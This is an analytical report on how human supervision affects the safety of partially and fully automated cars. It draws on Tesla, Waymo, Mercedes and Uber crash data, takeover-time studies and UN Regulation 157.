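Suppose that of 100 drivers who want to send a text, 10 switch to manual driving to do it and 90 wait. If the car lets all 100 text while it drives, the 10 become safer and the 90 become less safe. The change reduces crashes only if each of the 10 gains more than nine times as much as each of the 90 loses. Nobody has published the real numbers.

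Tesla later moved in this direction when it began tolerating texting in some traffic. Musk had called the car "a little strict about keeping eyes on the road" and said Tesla would look closely at its safety statistics first, according to Rogelberg's *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text* (2025). The change only stopped the car from warning the driver or switching the system off, and the driver remained liable, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Allows Texting While Using FSD In Certain Situations* (2025).

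The safety statistics are a poor guide to that decision because they reflect the value of *c* under the old rule, when drivers were not supposed to text and their cars warned them if they looked away. IIHS scientist Alexandra Mueller told Rogelberg that existing safety assessments of the technology would no longer apply if drivers were encouraged to multitask, because that changes how the driver and the system work together.

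In its application to European regulators, Tesla argued that some limits in international rules for driver assistance "prevent adoption" of a system that makes roads safer, by making it less usable and comfortable. That argument depends on the system causing the lower crash rates that Tesla reports, which Tesla's comparisons can't show.

There is little direct evidence on whether alerts make people use automation more or less. In the month-long Autopilot study, most drivers who were locked out tried to switch the system back on, so the lockouts had evidently not put them off. But this doesn't show whether people would gradually use a strict system less over several months.

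Camera monitoring has not stopped people from using Full Self-Driving. The system's share of the miles in Tesla's North American data rose from about 2% in 2024 to 7% in 2025. Over the same two years, the software improved, Tesla offered free trials, and more people bought the cars these figures cover, which have the newer computer. The share might have grown even more with fewer alerts.

### Can better alerts avoid the trade-off?

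More accurate alerts could make drivers both more attentive and less annoyed. Removing false alarms, such as those given to Autopilot users who already had a hand on the wheel, would reduce annoyance without letting anyone pay less attention. Switching from steering sensors to cameras prevents some of these alarms, since drivers who watch the road no longer have to keep turning the wheel to prove it. One of Tesla's requests to European regulators was to stop asking for hands on the wheel whenever the camera can see the driver.

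More accurate phone detection doesn't help with the people Musk described, because it gives them more reason to switch the automation off. A carmaker could reduce that incentive by making the camera warn about phones during manual driving too. Tesla already uses the cabin camera to check for drowsiness during manual driving. Drivers might resent the extra warnings, but they could no longer avoid them by switching the automation off.

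Koopman wants driver monitoring to become what he calls attention management. The car would help the driver stay attentive, drive more cautiously once it detected a lapse, come to a safe stop if the driver did not respond, and keep the automation off for people who would not pay attention. In the model, driving more cautiously lowers *L* when *c* is low, so it can prevent crashes even if an alert fails to restore the driver's attention.

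Tesla has asked European regulators to let Full Self-Driving start maneuvers such as lane changes even when the camera has detected an inattentive driver or the car has just given a warning. It cites data showing far fewer minor collisions during lane changes with the system on than in manual driving. The request has some merit, because staying behind a slowing truck is not always safer than passing it. But changing lanes while the driver is inattentive adds a chance for the car to make an error when the driver is least likely to catch it, and collision rates for all lane changes don't show how large that risk is.

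### When the driver's intervention causes the crash

So far *m* has been zero, but attentive drivers sometimes make things worse. The clearest case happened in October 2018 in Mountain View, California. According to Waymo's (2018) collision report, one of its test cars was driving itself at about 21 mph when a car on its left began to move into its lane to get around a truck. The test driver took over "out of an abundance of caution" and steered into the lane on the right. A motorcyclist going about 28 mph had just entered that lane to overtake, and the two collided. The motorcyclist reported injuries.

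The test driver was a trained professional who was watching the road and reacted quickly. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) reports that the automated system had been tracking both the motorcycle and the car. In Waymo's simulation, the system would have slowed down, moved over slightly within its lane and avoided both. If the simulation is right, nobody would have been hurt if the driver had been inattentive and done nothing.

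Waymo stood to benefit from that conclusion, and a simulation relies on assumptions about how the other people would have reacted. But the account is plausible, because a person can look in only one direction at a time, while the car's sensors cover every direction at once. As automated cars improve, the car will already be handling more of the situations that alarm a driver.

The 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, is harder to interpret. On the evening of June 19, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight through an intersection where the road ended and traffic had to turn right. It hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

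Condon (2026) reported in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* that the driver had told police the self-driving software was on. According to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, he also said he had passed out, and his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". He may have pressed the accelerator on purpose to go faster, mistaken it for the brake, or pressed it while unconscious.

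The first of these would be ordinary speeding, the second would clearly be a failed attempt to supervise the car, and in the third the driver would not have been supervising at all. None would be a good argument against requiring attention, because the pedal would have worked the same way without the requirement.

Some of the coverage claimed more than the investigators did. The headline on Condon's article said a human had been steering, but the NTSB mentions only the accelerator. The Next Web's summary said the NTSB had found the driver responsible, but the agency is still determining the probable cause.

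The crash shows that a driver can override partial automation with fatal results, and that a driver's claim that the system was on doesn't establish that it was in control. It can't show how often this happens or what the car would have done if the driver had left the pedal alone. It also raises the design question of whether a car should accept full acceleration toward the end of a residential street. Tesla lists protection against pedal mistakes among its safety features, but the NTSB's account doesn't mention whether this protection activated.

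In 111 crashes before the 2023 Autopilot recall, drivers seem to have switched off the automated steering by accident. An attention check that requires drivers to turn the wheel slightly could conceivably have caused some of these crashes, if a driver turned it too far. The crash counts do not show whether this happened.

Remote operators have also crashed cars after taking over. Electrek (2026) describes three such crashes among the 22 that Tesla had reported for its driverless system. In one, a remote operator took control of a car that would not move forward and drove it over a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In another, an operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. In both cases, the operator took over to help with navigation when no crash was imminent. These crashes are only partly comparable to those of a supervising driver, but they show that a person who takes over can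 create a new hazard.

A supervising driver makes the car less safe overall if *m* is greater than *cL*, so the safer the car, the smaller the *m* at which supervision does harm. Suppose drivers catch 40% of the car's dangerous errors and cause one crash per 50 million miles by intervening, so that *c* is 0.4 and *m* is 0.02. Supervision then does more harm than good once *L* falls below 0.05, or one potential crash per 20 million miles. An attention requirement does more harm than good if it causes more crashes, by making drivers more likely to intervene, than it prevents by raising *c*.

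### Which of these quantities are known?

Only the combined crash rate comes from large amounts of real driving. The others rest on small experiments, single cases or assumptions.

| Quantity | Measured | Still a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Crash rate, *L*(1 − *c*) + *m* | Tesla's collisions per mile | What the same drivers' rate would be without the attention requirement |
| Dangerous errors, *L* | Rough figures for critical interventions | How many would have ended in a crash |
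| Share caught, *c* | Responses to a few staged failures | The share caught in traffic, and how it changes as cars improve |
| Harmful interventions, *m* | Individual crashes | The rate per mile, and how much of it attention requirements cause |
| Displacement, *d* | Total miles with the system on | How many miles people drive manually to avoid alerts |

Carmakers could narrow down *L*, *c* and *m* by routinely running simulations like the one Waymo ran after the motorcycle crash. Each time a driver takes over, the company could simulate what the car would have done and record whether the driver prevented a crash, made no difference or created a new danger. For crashes in which the driver did nothing, it could estimate whether the driver had time to act. The simulations would be least reliable when the outcome depended on how other people reacted. Outside researchers would need the original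 recordings to check them.

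## Can a driver who was not watching take over in time?

In driving simulators, most people start to brake or steer within a few seconds of a takeover request, but some take more than 20. Conditional automation lets drivers look away until they get a request, so safety depends less on their vigilance than on whether the car gives enough warning and what it does if they don't respond.

### From the signal to a safe maneuver

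Suppose a driver is reading a tablet in slow highway traffic when heavy rain starts to blind the car's sensors, and the car sounds a chime. The driver has to notice the chime, look up, and work out what the surrounding traffic is doing. They then have to put down the tablet, reach the wheel and pedals, decide whether to brake or steer, and do it. Some of these steps can overlap, since the driver can reach for the wheel while still scanning the road.

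*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments that measure how long drivers take to resume control. Researchers may record when the driver's gaze starts to move, when it reaches the road, when the hands reach the wheel, and when the driver first brakes or steers. Takeover time runs from the request, or from the appearance of a hazard if there is no request, to the first braking or steering action.

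Many experiments count a driver as having taken over once they have turned the wheel two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. A driver can do either without having the car under stable control. A driver who checks the mirrors before changing lanes has a longer takeover time than one who swerves without looking, but is probably safer. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which people with little time or a high mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

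### How long do people take?

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group or test condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

The table shows how much various conditions changed the average when researchers compared them within the same study.

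| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Doing a visual task without holding a device | +0.29 s |
| Having eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s (five or fewer studies) |
| Having more time available | +1.35 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| Getting a sound instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 s (five or fewer studies) |

Handheld devices probably delay takeovers mainly because drivers have to move their arms. In another experiment the review cites, moving from the task to the controls took longer than noticing and understanding the signal. The review recommends banning handheld tasks wherever a takeover might be urgent and suggests a mounted display could be safer.

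Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, so a slow takeover is not necessarily a bad one. Takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations, such as when a collision was no more than eight seconds away, and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. An earlier review found averages of 1.14 seconds when drivers had three seconds to respond and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. Drivers used about two of the four extra seconds, perhaps to check their mirrors or adjust their position. Liang (2025) cites the meta-analysis as evidence that extra time also improves how well people take over, but the meta-analysis measured only speed, and the evidence on quality comes from smaller reviews.

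The 2.72-second average may understate how long a truly surprised driver takes to respond. Most of the studies tested each person under more than one condition, and practice makes people faster. They also left out anyone who never responded. But people in a simulator are in no danger, so they may respond less urgently than they would on the road.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-emergency takeovers, such as a planned exit from a highway. They tested 26 people aged 20 to 52 at a simulated 70 mph, with and without another task. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to Eureka Magazine's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. Drivers busy with another task took longer, and their times varied more.

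The slowest takeover took 25.7 seconds, during which the car traveled about 800 meters of simulated road. The driver may not have needed that long, because nothing in the situation called for hurry. But a driver who doesn't realize that a takeover request is urgent may respond just as slowly to a real problem.

### Where drivers look during a takeover

In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 34 people in a simulator built around a real Peugeot. The car drove itself through suburbs, roadworks and a highway traffic jam, while a tablet showed the car's speed limit, upcoming events and how well the car could perceive its surroundings. Several times, the car signaled people to take over, which they could do by steering or pressing a pedal.

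People looked mostly at the road when driving manually, but they looked at the tablet for long periods while the car drove, even though they had no phone or other task to distract them. During takeovers, they looked back and forth between the tablet and the road. A display meant to keep drivers informed can therefore draw their attention away from the road.

The experiment's results apply less to drivers who are reading or watching a film, because the participants were supposed to stay focused on driving. The experiment also took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, earlier than its publication date suggests. Cai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pipkorn and colleagues in which drivers directed 41% of their gaze at the road during automated driving, compared with 75% during manual driving. The share directed at the instrument panel rose to 40% after a takeover request, then fell below 30%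 once drivers were back in control. A message on the panel may therefore draw drivers' eyes away from the road when they most need to watch it.

Taking over is harder for drivers who have been asleep, because people can be groggy and confused for some time after waking. The eyes-closed result in the meta-analysis does not measure this grogginess, since a person can close their eyes and stay alert. The driver who fell asleep in the Volvo track experiments pressed the wrong pedal, and doing that quickly would be worse than not responding.

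### Why the slowest drivers matter most

If a car gives ten seconds of warning, a driver who needs three can take over in time. The risk comes from the few drivers who need more than ten seconds, and the average takeover time can be below ten seconds even when some drivers need longer.

In a hypothetical comparison of two takeover request designs, every driver takes five seconds to take over with the first, while with the second, 98% take three seconds and 2% take 15. The second has the shorter average, 3.24 seconds, but 2% of drivers using it have still not taken over after ten seconds, when everyone using the first has. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) makes a similar point about Eriksson and Stanton's results, advising designers to consider the full range of times as well as the average.

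Experiments are too small to measure the rarest failures. Even if each of the 4,556 people in the meta-analysis had responded successfully to one request, the true failure rate could have been as high as about 1 in 1,500, with 95% confidence. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes may come from cases rarer than 1 in 100,000, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. They found that conditions with longer average takeover times also had more variation between drivers, so the average gives some indication of how slow the slower drivers are. But they say their results cannot establish how much warning is safe.

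### Ten seconds at highway speed

UN Regulation 157, the main international rule for conditional automation, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on highways without supervision. According to the United Nations treaty record, it came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. A later amendment, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions for changing lanes.

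The regulation generally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. Earlier reviews of takeover experiments suggested that less than seven seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver and that ten was probably adequate. The table shows how far a car would travel at constant speed during various takeover times.

| Time before the driver acts | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
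|---|---|---|
| 1.9 s (Eriksson and Stanton's fastest) | 32 m | 69 m |
| 2.7 s (average in the meta-analysis) | 45 m | 98 m |
| 10 s (usual minimum warning) | 167 m | 361 m |
| 25.7 s (Eriksson and Stanton's slowest) | 428 m | 928 m |

The car must keep driving safely throughout the warning period. If a collision is imminent, it must brake or steer by itself, because a ten-second warning does not help if a truck cuts in two seconds ahead.

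The distances matter mainly because they determine how early the car must detect that it is approaching a limit. If nobody responds to the ten-second warning, the car normally slows at no more than 4 meters per second squared. At that rate, it needs another 35 meters to stop from 60 km/h and 163 meters from 130 km/h. Including the warning period, it travels about 200 meters from 60 km/h and 520 meters from 130 km/h.

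For a limit known in advance, such as the end of the approved road, the regulation requires a takeover request early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, the request would have to come 520 meters ahead, which is farther than most car sensors can reliably detect, so the car would usually need a map. For an unexpected problem, such as sudden rain, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. After a severe fault, it may begin stopping immediately.

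### Being available instead of watching

Regulation 157 replaces the requirement to watch the road with a requirement to be available. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened and be able to respond to a request to take over. The original text, reproduced by Lexploria, requires the car to check for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. The car must have detected at least two kinds of sign in the last 30 seconds.

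If the car can't confirm this, it must warn the driver at once. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request. A driver who fell asleep just after showing the necessary signs could therefore sleep for about 55 seconds before the car began to stop: 30 until the warning, 15 until the request and 10 more without responding to it. At 130 km/h, the car would cover about two kilometers in that time.

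A system can check for signs that a driver is awake and in position more easily than it can measure attention, because it doesn't need to work out whether the driver has understood the traffic. But a driver who shows these signs may still be unfit to take over. A drunk driver might blink and move normally, and someone absorbed in a video game might show every required sign.

When the car issues a takeover request, it must shut off films or games on its built-in screens, according to the amended regulation reproduced by MarkLines. This removes one reason to keep looking away but doesn't affect a phone in the driver's hand, the kind of distraction that slowed people most in the meta-analysis. If the driver does not respond, the request must intensify within four seconds.

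If the driver does not respond within ten seconds of the takeover request, the car begins what the regulation calls a minimum risk maneuver. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, usually in its lane. A car traveling at 60 km/h would stop about 14 seconds after the request, and one traveling at 130 km/h after about 19 seconds. In either case, the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study would have responded after the car had stopped.

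If the driver never responds, stopping protects the people in the car but leaves the car stationary on a highway. The two fatal BlueCruise crashes show how dangerous that can be, especially at night. The danger is much smaller in a traffic jam, where following cars are already moving slowly. The 130 km/h limit therefore makes it more important that drivers respond, or that the car can reach the shoulder.

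The risk from takeover requests has two parts. Let *f* be the share of requests that drivers fail to answer in time, *k* the chance that the resulting stop leads to a crash, and *b* the chance that a driver who does answer crashes while taking over. The number of crashes per request is

*f* × *k* + (1 − *f*) × *b*

If 1% of takeover requests go unanswered, one in 1,000 of the resulting stops leads to a crash, and one in 10,000 answered requests leads to a crash, then drivers who answered have about ten times as many crashes as drivers who did not. These numbers are invented, but in a case like this, counting only unanswered requests would miss most of the crashes. A louder alarm that frightened people into acting sooner could reduce the share of unanswered requests (*f*) and still cause more crashes by raising the crash rate among answered ones (*b*).

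### What happened to Drive Pilot

German regulators approved Mercedes's Drive Pilot in late 2021, making Mercedes the first carmaker to get approval for a production system of this kind under Regulation 157. The system reached Nevada and California in 2023. Drivers could watch videos or play games while it was on, and Mercedes accepted responsibility for crashes, according to 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese news report. Drivers had ten seconds to resume control after a request, according to EVMagz.

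American owners could use Mercedes's Level 3 system only on certain highways, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. The system also needed another vehicle to follow. Owners paid $2,500 a year for it, on top of the cost of the hardware. In Germany, Mercedes later raised the top speed from 60 to 95 km/h (Gallardo, 2025, *The 2026 Mercedes S-Class Comes With Major Autonomous Driving Update*).

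There appears to be no public crash rate for Drive Pilot, and the system may not have covered enough miles to produce a useful one. Manually driven Teslas had about 0.21 major collisions per million highway miles in the 2025 data. A conditional system would need to drive about 14 million miles without a major collision to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. If 1,000 cars each used the system for an hour a week at 30 mph, reaching that distance would take nine years. Even then, the comparison would be unfair, because crashes in slow traffic rarely set off airbags.

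Takeover records would be informative much sooner. Regulation 157 requires cars to log takeover requests and minimum risk maneuvers, so a carmaker could publish how often drivers failed to respond. With video or sensor data, it could also report how often they responded badly. No carmaker appears to have published either figure.

Mercedes dropped Drive Pilot from the updated S-Class in January 2026 and later from the updated EQS. InsideEVs reported that it was unclear what would happen to existing users. Mercedes told WardsAuto that it was working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). But in November its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said the company planned to skip Level 3 and go straight to driverless operation, which he expected in production cars only after 2030.

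Other carmakers have also pulled back. BMW does not offer its Level 3 system on the updated 7 Series because demand was weak, although it is still developing the technology (Padeanu, 2026, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*). Stellantis announced in 2025 that its system was ready for use, then shelved it without putting it on sale. An industry analysis cited in 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) attributes the retreat to high costs, narrow operating conditions and infrequent use. Carmakers also face more legal risk when the car is responsible for driving.

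None of these explanations suggests that drivers were failing to take over, so the retreat is not evidence that conditional automation was unsafe. But these companies are returning to systems that need a watching driver. Mercedes plans to offer American customers hands-free highway driving at up to 85 mph from spring 2027, according to DeMattia in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*. That is more than twice Drive Pilot's American top speed, but the driver will have to watch the road throughout.

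## How safe are cars that need no one to watch?

Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same city streets, even though nobody aboard has to watch the road. The evidence is strong for crashes in general, but there is still too little data to judge fatal ones. Almost all of it comes from one company, because other operators do not publish their driverless mileage.

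*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the newest independent study, from IIHS, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024 with human driving in the same areas and years. Companies must report even minor crashes of automated cars to the federal regulator, while human drivers report mainly their more serious crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it.

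IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes met that standard. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rate as 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a range of roughly 60% to 76% to allow for chance in a count of 64 crashes. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

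Waymo publishes its own comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. The ranges in the table come from the approximate crash counts and treat the human benchmark as exact, so the true uncertainty is larger.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
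| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | 92% to 98% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

### Which crashes remain?

The reduction varies a lot between types of crash. Waymo estimates how many injury crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Injury crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
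|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 |
| With motorcycles | 43 | 8 |

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear, and in most crashes of this kind another driver probably hit the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. An automated car has limited ability to prevent a distracted driver from hitting it from behind.

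In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found a similar pattern in federal reports from all operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were the striking vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Excluding the operator that files most of the reports hardly changes the estimate, but the 95% interval then runs from 0 to 45 per 100. Jang's method compares only the mix of crashes, so it can't show whether the other companies' cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

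### Is the comparison fair?

Waymo compares its cars with the average for all drivers in the same places, including those who are drunk, tired or texting. The comparison therefore estimates what would happen if Waymo replaced a typical mix of drivers. It doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver, and Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for such drivers.

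The average car is also older than a Waymo and has weaker safety features, but this seems to explain little of the difference. In an insurance study that Waymo describes, covering about 25 million miles, Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those of the general population and 90% lower than those of cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

Another concern is that many of the cars were empty, which left fewer people to be hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes happened with no passenger aboard, and estimated that this accounts for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human drivers in the share of crashes that injure someone. The estimate doesn't cover how often crashes happen. Airbags in a Waymo deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injury crashes, so empty seats can't explain most of Waymo's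 result.

Waymo also raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be roughly 75%. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where it drives most. This may be one reason Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco while IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there, though the two figures also cover different kinds of crash and different years.

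The results apply only to the conditions in which the cars drive. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because its cars have driven few miles on them, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Passengers don't need to watch the road, but the service still depends on some human attention, because in confusing situations a car can contact a remote worker for information about its surroundings.

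Finally, the companies write the crash descriptions themselves. Jang had a language model read them to work out which vehicle had hit the other. Of 26 crashes in which the recorded contact points showed that the automated car hit the other vehicle, the model identified only seven. IIHS's researchers also relied on these descriptions, so their judgments about blame are less reliable than their crash counts.

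### Fatal crashes and faults that crash rates miss

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes. If human drivers on the same streets were involved in one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would average 2.7 over 271 million miles, and would have none about 7% of the time by chance. Even a record with no fatal crashes over that distance would therefore not meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

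The closest substitute is the category of serious injury or death, but it contains only about three Waymo crashes, compared with an expected 58. Waymo needs a police report to confirm that an injury was serious, and it marks the case as unknown when it can't get one in time. Three more confirmed cases would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they come from Waymo's simulation of its own product.

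Cars with a low crash rate can also have a dangerous fault that has not yet hurt many people. In 2025 Waymo recalled its software after cars ran into gates and chains, and again after cars drove past stopped school buses. Driving past a stopped school bus does not raise the crash rate unless the car hits someone, but a watching driver might have corrected the error. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, and NHTSA opened an investigation.

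IIHS president David Harkey said current data are not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues consider their method of reading every description unsustainable as the fleets grow.

### Why Google gave up on supervised driving

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project and at first considered a product that drivers would have to supervise. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes the trial that changed the company's mind. In the fall of 2012, Google lent automated Lexus cars to employees who did not work on the project. They drove to the freeway themselves, settled into a lane and switched the system on. They had signed forms promising to pay attention all the time and knew a camera was recording them.

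The volunteers loved it. One woman said she now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But they didn't pay attention as they had promised. One man turned around at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. In 2017 the company's chief executive also described testers napping and putting on makeup, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017). Arkansas Online's *Robot cars can't count on people* (2017) reported that former engineers described people climbing out of a window while the car was moving, but that the company disputed their account.

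Google had warned the volunteers that it would take the car away if the cameras showed them ignoring its instructions, according to Matousek in *Google's self-driving car project stopped working on a system*. But a penalty that depends on someone watching the video later may be easy to forget on a dull commute.

Google considered features to keep drivers engaged, then decided to build cars that need no driver. It also wanted to help people who can't drive. The account has no figures for how many volunteers were inattentive or for how long, and it doesn't mention any crashes. It shows that one company with a working system judged the attention problem to be about as hard as full automation. Other carmakers chose driver monitoring to address the same problem.

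### The Uber crash in Tempe

Google's volunteers were ordinary commuters, but a company testing unfinished software can hire and train safety drivers whose only job is to supervise the car. Uber did this in Tempe, Arizona, where one of its test cars killed a 49-year-old woman as she pushed a bicycle across a road on the night of March 18, 2018.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the car's software and its operator were doing.

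| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman by radar and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
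| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in its lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognizes that a collision is imminent and holds off braking for one second | Looking down, then up at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

The car hit her at 39 mph. Its sensors had worked, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement and treated her as a new object. The software also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

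Uber's engineers deliberately included the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. They left emergencies to the operator, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, the software would not brake hard even to make the impact less severe. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking while Uber's system was driving, because the two systems interfered. In Volvo's simulations, the automatic braking would have avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

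The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone for the whole trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She had completed three weeks of training and driven that route in automated mode 73 times.

The NTSB concludes that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The operator left the last curve before the crash site 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculates that she could have stopped in time if she had braked within the first 1.9 seconds. This calculation appears to subtract the time needed to stop from the time to impact at full speed. But a car takes longer to cover the same distance while braking, so she had about 2.7 seconds to start braking, which strengthens the NTSB's conclusion.

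A warning after five seconds of looking away, like Ford's, would have sounded about one second before impact, too late to help. But it would also have sounded more than 23 minutes earlier, during the 26.5-second look away. If it had alerted a supervisor too, Uber might have ended the trip.

### Do paid safety drivers do better than owners?

There is no good measurement of how crash rates differ with and without a safety driver. IIHS counted 25 police-reportable Waymo crashes under supervision and 64 without a driver, but there is no matching figure for supervised miles. Test cars with safety drivers also tend to run newer software in less familiar places, so a simple comparison of crash rates would mislead even if the mileage were available.

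The Tempe case shows that pay and training are not enough without oversight. Uber had a camera facing the operator and a rule against phones, but supervisors rarely looked at the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found that 18 operators had broken the phone rule and dismissed nine of them. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe at the time of the crash, but these figures don't show how common phone use was, because supervisors usually checked only after someone reported a problem. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed video of the operator involved in the crash.

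The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction, and that contributing factors included Uber's poor oversight and its failure to guard against complacency. It also criticized Uber for removing the second operator from its cars about five months before the crash. The second operator's job had been to log unusual events. Uber gave the driver a tablet to do this instead, so it could run more cars with the same staff.

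A second person could in principle help a great deal. If two people each missed 30% of hazards independently, they would both miss only 9% of them. In practice, two people on the same dull route may relax together, and the one in the passenger seat can only shout a warning, which takes up some of the few seconds available to react. Uber's second operators had spent part of their time looking at a laptop. A second operator might help more as a deterrent, because the first would be less likely to watch television for 39 minutes beside a colleague whose job is to test the car.

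When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, limited driving to four hours per shift and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. The camera also sent a report to a supervisor, and in the truck fleets described earlier, monitoring worked best when someone at the company followed up. But Uber also cut its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph and rewrote the software, so its later record could not show how much the second person or the camera contributed.

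Safety drivers can therefore have advantages that private owners lack, such as short shifts, a partner and monitoring by their employer. The benefit depends on whether the employer uses these measures. Even an attentive professional can make a situation worse, as Waymo's test driver did in the motorcycle crash.

### Tesla's robotaxis with and without staff

Tesla's robotaxi service could in theory provide a direct test, since it has run similar cars with and without an employee aboard. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Ys, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). Tesla later removed the observers in some places.

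No published crash rates separate Tesla's staffed robotaxis from its driverless ones. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), published in a newsletter critical of Tesla, calculates from federal reports that robotaxi crashes have been growing faster than the service's mileage. Even if that is right, removing staff may not be the reason, because the service has also expanded into new areas. Tesla presumably removes staff first where its cars perform best, which would make driverless operation look safer than it would be elsewhere.

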